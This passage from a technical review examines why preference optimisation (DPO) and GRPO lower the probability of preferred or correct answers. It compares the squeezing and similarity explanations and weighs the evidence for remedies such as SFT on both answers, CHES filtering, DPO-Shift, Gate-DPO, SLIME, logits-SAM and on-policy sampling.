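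### Predicting which answer gains

For single tokens, the theory predicts that the tokens whose unembeddings align most with $W_+ - W_-$ will gain the most log-probability. Anyone with an open model can test this by ranking the vocabulary by alignment before training and checking whether the top tokens gain the most. The prediction holds only for the next small step, because the unembeddings and the hidden state change during training. It can't be used to work out how long "Yes" will lead before another spelling of "No" overtakes it.

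Long answers are much harder to analyse. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for any third answer that starts with a different token from either answer in the pair. The formula contains the alignment of the first token's unembedding and the inner products between the third answer's hidden states and those of the pair. Each inner product has a coefficient that may be positive or negative. The researchers say the coefficient's typical sign is hard to assess for answers in general, so a third answer that is similar to the preferred one won't necessarily gain probability.

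They do find that a third answer generally gets an extra upward push if it begins with the same tokens as the preferred answer, and an extra downward push if it begins like the disfavoured one. This agrees with the one-token-difference argument, in which the probability goes to answers that start like the preferred one.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Razin and colleagues' analysis as a result about single tokens, and says there is still no comprehensive account of how DPO changes probabilities. Their Theorem 3 does cover preferred answers of any length, but the criticism is fair for the third answer.

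*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on a single pair written by GPT-4o raised the probability of the preferred answer and of versions of it with synonyms or changed punctuation, while the probability of unrelated answers hardly changed. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests that it may lead to displacement. But by itself, spillover from the preferred answer moves probability towards good answers. The preferred answer becomes less likely only if enough of the downward push on the disfavoured answer spills over onto it.

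The theory also doesn't fully explain why refusals turned into compliance. Razin and colleagues liken a pair of refusals to the pair "No" and "Never", which explains why the preferred refusal might lose probability. It doesn't show that the probability should go to a compliant answer rather than to one of the many other possible refusals.

Razin and colleagues suggest that reported declines in mathematics and reasoning after DPO may be further cases of catastrophic displacement. They argue that almost any displacement is harmful because these problems have so few correct answers. The mathematics experiment by Yan and colleagues is a counterexample, because displacement occurred and scores still improved. A problem with only one correct result can still have many correct derivations, so training can shift probability from one correct solution to another.

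## Remedies and what they show about the causes

Squeezing and similarity suggest different remedies. If DPO does harm by pushing down answers that were already unlikely, developers could make those answers more likely beforehand or push them down less. If the harm comes from pairs whose answers the model represents similarly, developers could choose other pairs. Researchers have tried both approaches. Each attempt also tests the explanation behind it, but imperfectly, because most remedies change several things at once.

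### Making the disfavoured answer more likely first

Ren and Sutherland tested squeezing with an odd-looking change to SFT. They trained the model to imitate the disfavoured answers as well as the preferred ones, then ran DPO as usual. DPO would now be pushing down answers that SFT had made likely, which should weaken squeezing. They chose this test to isolate the harm from squeezing, because they suspected that on-policy sampling also helps in other ways.

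One copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B received two passes of ordinary SFT on 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH, and another received two passes of SFT on both answers in each example. Both copies then went through DPO with identical settings. The probabilities moved as predicted. In the copy trained on both answers, the tracked answers lost probability more slowly during DPO. The log-probability of that copy's most likely tokens dropped at the start of DPO and ended well below its value in the ordinary run. On UltraFeedback there was no initial drop, but these tokens gained probability more slowly at first.

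The researchers then had both models answer 1,000 test questions and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to choose the better answer. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model trained on both answers:

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the new model was slightly worse, as expected after training on poorer answers. After four passes, both judges rated it better. With about 1,000 comparisons, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 51.5% win rate after two passes, with Claude as judge, is indistinguishable from a tie. The judges also skipped degenerate answers, so the win rates leave out the repetitive text that squeezing may cause. Ren and Sutherland say such text was less common with the new method, but give no counts.

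Besides changing the disfavoured answers' starting probability, the extra SFT doubles the number of conversational examples the model trains on and changes the reference model, against which DPO measures the margin. A fairer control would use the same number of updates to train on a second good answer to each prompt, such as a rewording of the preferred one.

Mouiche and Bahi tried the same remedy on Pythia 410M with Anthropic-HH. Compared with ordinary DPO, the log-probability of unrelated answers fell less (20.3 instead of 27.6), but that of the preferred answers fell slightly more (12.2 instead of 11.9). This would make sense if squeezing caused much of the general decline, while the similarity of the two answers caused the preferred answer's fall. SFT on both answers makes the disfavoured answer more likely but leaves the two answers just as similar in wording. However, in Ren and Sutherland's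 runs the preferred answers lost probability more slowly with this remedy, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

### Choosing pairs whose answers differ

To test the similarity explanation, Razin and colleagues returned to the refusal experiment, in which DPO had made the models refuse less often. They ranked the training pairs by length-normalised CHES score and kept only the lowest 5%, or about 18 of some 370 pairs. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

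Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The drop had not occurred with the human-labelled off-policy pairs either.

The result supports the practical advice to use distinct answers. It is less conclusive about hidden states, because the score also sorts the pairs by content. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tend to have low scores, and in those pairs, unlike pairs of two refusals, the label directly trains the model to refuse. Selecting the mixed pairs by reading the answers might therefore work as well as selecting pairs by score. A stronger test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring pairs within the mixed group.

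The content of the labels can't explain the whole result, though. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, whereas pairs that merely failed to teach refusal would have been harmless. Razin and colleagues found much the same effect when they chose the winner of each pair at random instead of using a reward model, so a faulty preference between refusals isn't needed to explain the drop.

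Luo and colleagues repeated the Gemma-2B-IT version of the experiment with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the original. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts only from 80.5% to 77.0%, whereas Razin and colleagues had seen it fall to 54.8%. On the held-out prompts it fell from 72.3% to 70.8%, a difference of one prompt out of 65. The larger learning rate therefore seems to account for much of the original drop in refusals, although other training settings may also have differed.

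When Luo and colleagues also filtered out half of the pairs by CHES score, the refusal rate rose to 84.6% on the training prompts and 78.5% on the held-out ones. At this lower learning rate, the much milder filter was enough. The damage appears to come from similar pairs and large steps together, which is consistent with each step on a similar pair having a small harmful side effect.

### Holding up the preferred answer

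Other remedies act directly on the symptom. The simplest adds an SFT term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, to the preference loss. DPO-Positive, the variant that Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability. Let $d^+$ and $d^-$ be the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities relative to the reference model, so that the margin is $d^+ - d^-$. The DPO-Positive loss is

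$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[d^+ - d^- - \lambda\max(0,\,-d^+)\big]\Big)$$

As long as $d^+$ is positive, this is ordinary DPO. When $d^+$ is negative, the push on the preferred answer is $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the push on the disfavoured one.

The gradients $g_+$ and $g_-$ from the analysis by Yuan and colleagues show what this extra push costs. To first order, an additional push of strength $\lambda$ on the preferred answer changes the log-probability of that answer and the margin in proportion to

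$$\lambda\lVert g_+\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\big(\lVert g_+\rVert^2 - \langle g_+, g_-\rangle\big)$$

The preferred answer always gains probability, but the margin is smaller than DPO's exactly when $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$, which is also the condition under which DPO lowers the preferred answer's probability. For those pairs, part of DPO's margin comes from letting both answers become less likely, and holding up the preferred answer's probability removes that part.

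In this calculation, an extra push on the preferred answer works no matter why that answer's probability fell, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. The push also doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes.

Yang and colleagues instead weaken the push on the disfavoured answer. Their method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the disfavoured answer's term by a factor $f$, usually a little below 1:

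$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d^+ - f\,d^-\,]\big)$$

Compared with a DPO step of the same strength, the preferred answer's log-probability gains an extra $(1-f)\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$, and the margin changes by $(1-f)\big(\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \lVert g_-\rVert^2\big)$. Yang and colleagues calculated both quantities for Llama 3-8B after SFT, on the UltraFeedback test pairs. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so a smaller $f$ usually raises the preferred answer's log-probability more than DPO would. The change in the margin was negative for 81.7% of pairs, so a smaller $f$ also usually leaves the margin smaller than DPO would.

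These measurements are also a useful check on gradient entanglement, because they come from a model with 8 billion parameters rather than a simplified one. In that model, the two answers' gradients usually overlap, as the similarity explanation requires, but the measurements don't show how often the overlap is large enough to lower the preferred answer's probability.

A small change in $f$ can make the preferred answer's log-probability rise instead of fall. Suppose $\lVert g_+\rVert^2 = 1$, $\lVert g_-\rVert^2 = 2$ and $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle = 1.05$. A unit step of DPO lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.05 and widens the margin by 0.90. With $f = 0.9$, the same step raises the log-probability by 0.055 and widens the margin by 0.805, about a tenth less than with DPO.

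DPO-Shift also changes which policies have a low loss. Outcomes A, B and C of the invented example have the same DPO loss, 0.489. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $f = 0.9$, their losses become 0.498, 0.507 and 0.514, so outcome A, in which the preferred answer gains most, now has the lowest loss. The loss still doesn't include the third answer's probability, but it now rises if the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers fall by the same factor. The benefit of DPO-Shift could therefore come from this change in the loss as well as from weaker side effects at each step.

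The most extreme result is ambiguous in the same way. When Yang and colleagues set $f$ to 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. The slightly stronger negative gradient seems to have caused this, but with $f$ above 1 the loss also falls whenever both answers lose the same amount of log-probability. Training can then reduce the loss indefinitely by making all the answers in the dataset less likely.

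### Whether the preferred answer's probability matters

Some remedies keep the likelihood of the preferred answer from falling, on the assumption that this helps the model. Shi and colleagues disputed this in 2024, finding that a higher likelihood of the preferred answers, and even a larger margin over the rejected ones, need not improve a model and can make it worse. In their account, a higher likelihood goes with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one makes the outputs more varied and helps the model with unfamiliar prompts. They also warned that too much variety can harm performance.

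DPO-Shift offers a way to examine the claim, because a smaller $f$ gives the preferred answers higher probabilities. The table shows MT-Bench scores for some of the fixed values that Yang and colleagues tried:

| $f$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

The models that gave the preferred answers the most probability scored worst, which supports Shi and colleagues. For Llama, a moderate reduction in $f$ seemed to help. For Qwen, no fixed value beat DPO, though raising $f$ from 0.95 to 1 during training gave a score of 7.04. Of the 16 settings, including those that varied $f$ during training, seven beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. Some of these small gains may be due to chance.

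Yang and colleagues also compared DPO-Shift with DPO directly, using a judge model that was given the dataset's reference answer and rated responses on both general quality and closeness to that answer. DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when $f$ was close to 1. But this test favours a method designed to keep the model close to the dataset's preferred answers, so it can't show whether closeness is desirable.

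More recent papers still treat a fall in the preferred answer's probability as a defect. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) argues that this fall makes a model unlearn valid syntax and reasoning patterns. Mouiche and Bahi also measure how far the probabilities of unrelated answers fall. Neither paper shows that raising the preferred answer's probability improves a model when everything else stays the same.

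The disagreement comes partly from differences between tasks. A fall in the preferred answer's probability matters more when the alternatives are harmful, as in the refusal experiment, than when many of them are good. In the first case, the fall is a useful warning sign, but developers still have to read what the model writes.

### Weakening the push on unlikely answers

DPO-Shift weakens the push on every disfavoured answer equally. The squeezing explanation implies that only pushes on unlikely answers need weakening, and Mouiche and Bahi designed Gradient-Gated DPO, or Gate-DPO, to do this. Their loss resembles that of DPO-Shift, but the factor depends on the current probability of each disfavoured answer:

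$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d^+ - g\,d^-\,]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the disfavoured answer's token probabilities. In the other, it is their tenth percentile, which reflects unlikely tokens that an average could hide. The gradient calculation treats $g$ as a constant, so training can't lower the loss by changing the gate.

The geometric-mean version uses $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$. The gate is then 0.99 when an answer's typical token probability is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and about 0.08 when it is 0.05. An answer the model would hardly ever give therefore receives almost no further push.

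Mouiche and Bahi compared the methods on Pythia 410M with Anthropic-HH. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the model after SFT:

| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

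With the gate, the preferred answers rose in log-probability instead of falling, and the unrelated ones hardly fell. The preferred answers rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The largest improvement over DPO was for Pythia 410M on UltraFeedback, where a fall of 7.3 became a rise of 11.8.

However, the margin shrank by about 40%. Any method that separates the answers less will probably have smaller side effects, so part of the improvement may come from milder training. IPO, which has no gate but aims for a limited margin, also removed most of the damage, which supports this explanation. Gate-DPO still did better than IPO at the same margin of 8.5. Another useful comparison would be an ordinary DPO run stopped at that margin.

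The tenth-percentile version raises further doubts about whether the targeting matters. Because its threshold is only $\tau = 0.005$, the gate can't fall below 0.44. For every answer whose tenth percentile is under 0.01, the gate lies between 0.44 and 0.56. If most disfavoured answers fall in that range, this version is nearly the same as DPO-Shift with $f$ around 0.5. A run with a constant factor equal to the average gate would show how much the method gains from distinguishing between answers.

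The gate also strengthens the push on the preferred answer. It keeps the quantity inside the logistic function smaller, which delays the decline of DPO's scaling factor. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge this and confirm that the factor declined more slowly in seven of the eight configurations. The preferred answers may have gained probability for this reason, even if squeezing played only a small part.

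The evidence on the quality of the models' answers is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged answers to 30 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback. Across 32 comparisons, they preferred the gated variants 52.0% to 68.7% of the time. All 32 results favour gating, but they aren't independent because they reuse the same 30 prompts.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* had proposed a similar idea for vision-language models in 2025. Its cooling-weighted DPO multiplies the disfavoured answer's term by a weight based on that answer's average token log-probability, so that easy negatives, which already have low probability under the model, contribute little. Before this stage, the model goes through a gentle form of SFT that includes disfavoured answers at low weight. The paper reports steadier training and higher win rates than ordinary DPO. Both the weaker push on easy negatives and the SFT stage, which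 is much like Ren and Sutherland's, should reduce squeezing.

### Stopping tokens from becoming too rare

SLIME, the method that Afanasyev and Iov propose, goes further and penalises the model when tokens in the disfavoured answer become too unlikely. It has no reference model, and its loss is the sum of three terms:

$$L_w = -\lambda_w\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

$$L_l = \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in y^-}\Big[\operatorname{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t)-\delta\big)^{p}\Big]$$

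$$L_d = \lambda_d\,\max(0,\,m_h-\Delta)\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big)$$

Here $\Delta = \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$, and $\operatorname{softplus}(u) = \log(1+e^u)$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,u)$. The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred answer. The second penalises low probabilities for the tokens $t$ of the disfavoured answer. With the paper's settings, $\delta = 1.25$ and $p = 2.5$, a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.14 before weighting by $\lambda_l$, and one with a probability of 0.0001 contributes about 179. The third term separates the two answers and disappears once $\Delta$ reaches $m_h = 1.5$, so it stops pushing the disfavoured answer down at that point.

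Afanasyev and Iov trained Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on UltraFeedback, using a third of the data for SFT and the rest for preference training. They report that SLIME beats DPO and SimPO (which, like SLIME, uses no reference model) on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and that removing the SFT term or the protective penalty makes the trained model less robust.

The squeezing explanation implies that a penalty on rare tokens should help, and SLIME includes one. But SLIME also drops the reference model, adds an SFT term to imitate the preferred answers, and limits the margin. SFT terms and limited margins reduce displacement even without such a penalty, so SLIME's better benchmark scores don't show that squeezing was the problem.

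### Changing the optimiser

Luo and colleagues leave the data and the loss alone and change the update. They start from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss is flat. Their version, logits-SAM, moves only the output layer $W$, so the gradient comes from

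$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\left(W + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\lVert\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\rVert},\;\theta\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the distance and $\theta$ stands for all the other parameters. Full SAM nearly doubles the training time, but logits-SAM adds only 2–3%.

The method follows from their account of squeezing in terms of curvature. In the classifier with fixed features, a negative step makes the residual grow in each direction of curvature $\lambda_k$ by a factor of about $1 + h\lambda_k$. With the right sign of $\rho$, SAM changes this to

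$$1 + h\big(\lambda_k - \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2\big)$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is proportional to $\rho$. The correction grows with the square of the curvature, so it acts most strongly where squeezing is worst. In the four-answer example, the two largest curvatures are about 0.41 and 0.13. With $\tilde\rho = 0.5$, SAM would slow the growth by 20% in the first direction and 7% in the second.

In their runs on GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, SAM behaved as predicted. The preferred answers gained probability, the disfavoured ones fell more slowly, and the most confident responses stopped gaining. The models also performed better on most tests. For Pythia 2.8B, GPT-5-mini judged the model's answers against those of the SFT model and against the dataset's preferred answers. The Mistral 7B models took standard benchmarks:

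| Model and test | DPO | With logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, Anthropic-HH, wins against SFT | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| The same, wins against preferred answers | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries, wins against SFT | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| The same, wins against preferred answers | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |
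| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 5.49 | 5.79 |

These gains depend on $\rho$. On Anthropic-HH, only one of the four values tested gave more wins than DPO against the SFT model. On the Reddit summaries, only one gave more wins than DPO against the preferred answers. Luo and colleagues tuned $\rho$ for logits-SAM and kept the other settings fixed, which gave their method an extra chance of a good result.

The perturbation is also so small that curvature is harder to accept as the full explanation. Moving $W$ by a distance $\rho$ changes a logit by at most $\rho$ times the length of the hidden state. With $\rho = 10^{-4}$, the best value for Pythia 2.8B, and a hidden state of length 100, the change is at most 0.01. Small corrections can accumulate over many tokens and steps, but the correction at one position in a real run is smaller than the one in the four-answer example.

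SAM also often improves generalisation in ordinary supervised learning, where there is no negative gradient. For Mistral 7B, logits-SAM reached a similar training loss to the usual optimiser but a lower loss on held-out pairs, a usual sign of better generalisation. Comparing its benefits in DPO and SFT on the same data would help separate this general effect from a specific effect on squeezing.

In the repeated refusal experiment, logits-SAM raised Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts to 81.4%, just above the original 80.5%. Combining it with CHES filtering raised the rate to 93.2%, compared with 84.6% for filtering alone. On the 65 held-out prompts, the combined method produced 57 refusals and filtering alone produced 51. The combination may work because the two remedies address different causes, or because a better optimiser can prevent some of the damage that filtering does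 not.

### On-policy pairs

The most widely used remedy for unlikely disfavoured answers is to draw both answers in each pair from the model being trained. The mathematics results of Yan and colleagues, and the use of online DPO for models such as Apertus 1.5 and Ministral 3, are good evidence that this on-policy data can help. They are weaker evidence that squeezing caused the problem, because on-policy pairs also match the model's style and concentrate on mistakes it makes, and either could explain the improvement.

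In the refusal experiment, the models lost many of their refusals even though they were trained on pairs they had written themselves, so on-policy sampling isn't enough. Sampling from the model solves one problem, but it often produces pairs of similar responses, which can worsen another.

If a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, two independent samples will both be refusals 81% of the time, and will include one refusal and one compliant answer only 18% of the time. So the better trained the model already is, the more often DPO trains it to prefer one version of the same good behaviour over another.

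Sampling more answers before choosing a pair reduces this problem. With 12 samples, as in the Apertus recipe, the chance of at least one refusal and one compliant answer rises to 72%. A judge that pairs the best answer with the worst would usually produce a pair with a clear contrast. Discarding prompts on which all the samples agree would remove most of the remaining cases.

Off-policy pairs can offer a clear contrast without any sampling, as the human-labelled pairs in the refusal experiment did, but their disfavoured answers may be very unlikely under the model. A developer choosing between the two sources therefore has to consider both how likely the disfavoured answer is and how much it differs from the preferred one. The remedies compare as follows:

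| Remedy | Cause targeted | Result | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on both answers | Unlikely disfavoured answers | Wins 60–69% of comparisons after four passes of DPO; preferred answers fall as much as before on Pythia 410M | Twice as much SFT |
| CHES filtering | Similar answers | Refusal rate rises instead of falling | The remaining pairs mostly contrast refusing with complying |
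| SFT term or DPO-Positive | None in particular; holds up the preferred answer | An SFT term prevents the loss of refusals | Works whatever the cause |
| DPO-Shift | Similar answers | Preferred answers more likely; mixed MT-Bench scores | The loss no longer treats a joint fall as free |
| Gate-DPO | Pushes on unlikely answers | Preferred answers gain 1.2 instead of losing 11.9 on Pythia 410M | Smaller margin and a longer-lasting upward push |
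| Cooling-weighted DPO | Easy negatives | Steadier training and more wins than DPO | Added SFT stage |
| SLIME | Tokens that become too rare | Reported to beat DPO on two benchmarks | SFT term and limited margin |
| logits-SAM | Growth along directions of high curvature | Arena-Hard score rises from 19.0% to 23.1% | Better generalisation and tuning of $\rho$ |
| On-policy pairs | Unlikely disfavoured answers | Best results in mathematics, but refusals lost | Training data that suit the model better |

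## The same effects in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning helps separate the two explanations. The model samples its own answers, so squeezing should weaken, as with on-policy pairs. But its right and wrong answers to the same question often share many steps, so any harm caused by the similarity between answers should remain.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model and many others. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with those of the group:

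$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets the push on every token of answer $i$, upward if it is positive and downward if it is negative. If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. If all eight get the same reward, the question has no effect.

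*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that with such rewards, GRPO amounts to preference optimisation between right and wrong answers. Ren analyses GRPO in the same framework as DPO. As in DPO, tokens in wrong answers receive a negative gradient, but the answers are freshly sampled, and the advantage replaces DPO's scaling factor.

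GRPO also limits how far it pushes a token before the model samples again. When training reuses a batch of answers, GRPO multiplies each push by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling. Once that ratio falls below a limit such as 0.8, GRPO stops pushing the token down. DPO on fixed pairs has no such cut-off. However, GRPO also divides by $s$, which strengthens the push on rare mistakes. Without the division, the one wrong answer in eight would get a push of only −0.875.

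### Correct answers that barely gain

Deng and colleagues, who include Ren and Sutherland, sampled eight answers per question from three models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. They kept only the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each question, they restarted from the original model, made a single GRPO update, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the right answers.

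On many questions the log-probability of the right answers hardly rose, and for the DeepSeek model it fell on a substantial share of questions. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. The term is broader than displacement in DPO because it includes small gains as well as losses.

When the researchers removed the negative pushes, the right answers gained far more, especially on the questions where they had gained least. The negative pushes had therefore been limiting their gains. However, some right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less without the negative pushes.

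The wrong answers to the most affected questions were often nearly correct, or had the correct result in the wrong format. To find which of their tokens do the damage, Deng and colleagues extended the theorem on long answers by Razin and colleagues from a pair to a group. Their score for the token at position $l$ of a wrong answer is

$$I_l = \sum_k \big[(e_{y_k}-\pi_k)\cdot(e_{y_l}-\pi_l)\big]\,\langle h_k, h_l\rangle$$

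where $k$ runs over every position in every right answer, $\pi$ and $e_y$ are as in the SFT push, and $h$ is the hidden state. A high score means that pushing the token down also lowers the right answers. Ren derives the same product as an approximation to the dot product of two gradients, which links the score to the influence kernel.

The bracket can be positive or negative. Suppose the model gives each of two words a probability of 0.5 at both positions, and the hidden states there are similar. If both answers use the same word, the bracket is +0.5, so lowering that word's probability in the wrong answer also lowers it in the right one. If they use different words, the bracket is −0.5, so lowering the probability of the wrong answer's word raises that of the right answer's word. Negative gradients can therefore make right answers less likely at steps they share with wrong answers and more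 likely at steps where they differ.

The score leaves out the effect of the unembeddings, which in the single-token theory explained why "Yes" could gain probability. It therefore tests only the part of the similarity account that concerns hidden states.

Deng and colleagues first checked a version of the score that covers a whole question. For the DeepSeek model, the ten highest-scoring questions out of 57 included five of the ten where right answers gained least. Ten questions picked at random would include fewer than two of these on average. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the ten highest-scoring questions out of 47 included six of the ten where right answers gained least.

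### Sparing the shared steps

The remedy weakens the push on high-scoring tokens. In one example, the task is to count the numbers below 30 that are both odd and prime. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but drops 29 at the end, so it counts eight instead of nine. Its high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to correct steps.

When the researchers removed the push on such tokens, the right answers to every question gained more than under ordinary GRPO. Removing the push on the same number of random tokens helped much less. This comparison is a better-controlled test of similarity than CHES filtering, because the questions and answers stay the same and only the choice of tokens differs.

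The researchers then trained models on MATH problems and averaged their scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with selected tokens spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The averages all improve, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The 3B model's gain comes almost entirely from AMC, a small benchmark on which five more correct answers raised its score from 35.0% to 47.5%. Its scores on two larger benchmarks fell. The comparison also lacks a full training run that spares randomly chosen tokens, so the gains could come from weaker negative pushes in general rather than from the choice of tokens to spare.

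Removing every negative push from the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run lowered the average from 41.1% to 39.8%, even though right answers had usually gained more probability without those pushes in the one-step test. As with DPO, making good answers more likely was not enough to improve the model.

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) also finds value in wrong answers. It describes SFT of a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 reasoning traces that all ended in wrong results. The trained model beat Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 31.67% on AIME 2024, a competition-mathematics benchmark. The trained model did 5–10% worse than one trained on traces with correct results. Wrong answers must therefore contain many useful steps, which GRPO makes less likely along with the mistakes.

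*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. Deng and colleagues found that near misses did the most to hold back the probability of right answers, but both findings can be true. When a wrong answer is a near miss, the upward and downward pushes on the steps it shares with the right answer largely cancel, so the right answer's total log-probability rises little. The rest of the update acts where the two answers differ, and that difference may be exactly what the model needs to learn.

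### Collapse in search agents

Small side effects can build up over a long training run. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that write search queries and read the retrieved passages before answering. Training with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for all four Qwen2.5 models they tested, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters.

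In the run described in most detail, the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat for about 60 steps and then declined slowly until about step 120, while the reward kept rising. After that, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and the reward fell. Single updates applied to the model at steps 120 to 140 lowered the probability of correct responses on more than half of the questions.

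The researchers blame steps that correct and wrong responses share, and text that the model finds unlikely. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. The probability of this first search fell faster than the probability of the text after it. Retrieved passages also make the model less confident in what it writes next, because they come from outside the model. Training pushes harder on these less likely tokens.

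Overlap alone can't explain the fall. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if every correct response and 60% of the wrong ones start with the same search, the overlap cancels only 60% of the upward push on that search. Something else must reverse the remaining push, such as different wordings of the same search or influence from later tokens. The unlikely tokens that the researchers emphasise are another possible cause.

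The collapse also looked unlike squeezing, which should make predictions more concentrated. Entropy rose sharply beforehand, and the models eventually produced random tokens. The rise in entropy and the fall in log-probability aren't independent signs, because the average log-probability of a model's own samples is the negative of its entropy.

To prevent the collapse, Deng, Li and colleagues added a penalty for lowering the probability of responses with non-negative advantages. It applies only when a whole search query or other action becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Without the penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at about step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps. Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7B base model, and from 39.6% to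 48.3% for the instruction-tuned version.

The baselines are the best checkpoints before collapse, so part of the gain may come from being able to train for longer. Like DPO-Positive, the penalty would work regardless of why the correct responses became less likely. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that falling probabilities lead to collapse than it is for any explanation of why they fall.

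### When negative pushes preserve variety

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) goes further by training on wrong answers alone. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, using only the wrong answers in one run and only the right ones in another, and compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO. They measured variety by Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

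The formulas from the squeezing analysis show why pushing down wrong answers can preserve variety. Suppose a question has two right methods and one wrong answer, and each has its own logit. The table gives the change in log-probability per unit of step size, to first order:

| | Main method | Second method | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answer common** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Push the wrong answer down | +0.42 | +0.12 | −0.78 |
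| Push the main method up | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| **Wrong answer rare** | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Push the wrong answer down | +0.15 | −0.27 | −1.53 |

When the wrong answer is common, lowering its probability makes both correct methods more likely, while raising the probability of the main method makes the second less likely. When the wrong answer is rare, lowering its probability also makes the second method less likely. This is the squeezing effect, but a model that samples its own answers gives the rare wrong answer only once in 50 attempts.

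Sampling also makes the two kinds of training more alike than they appear in the table. If each push is weighted by how often the model gives the answer, pushing up all the right answers produces the same average update as pushing down all the wrong ones, because raising the total probability of the right answers lowers that of the wrong ones by the same amount. In the first case, the second method gains 0.036 whether the right answers are pushed up or the wrong ones are pushed down.

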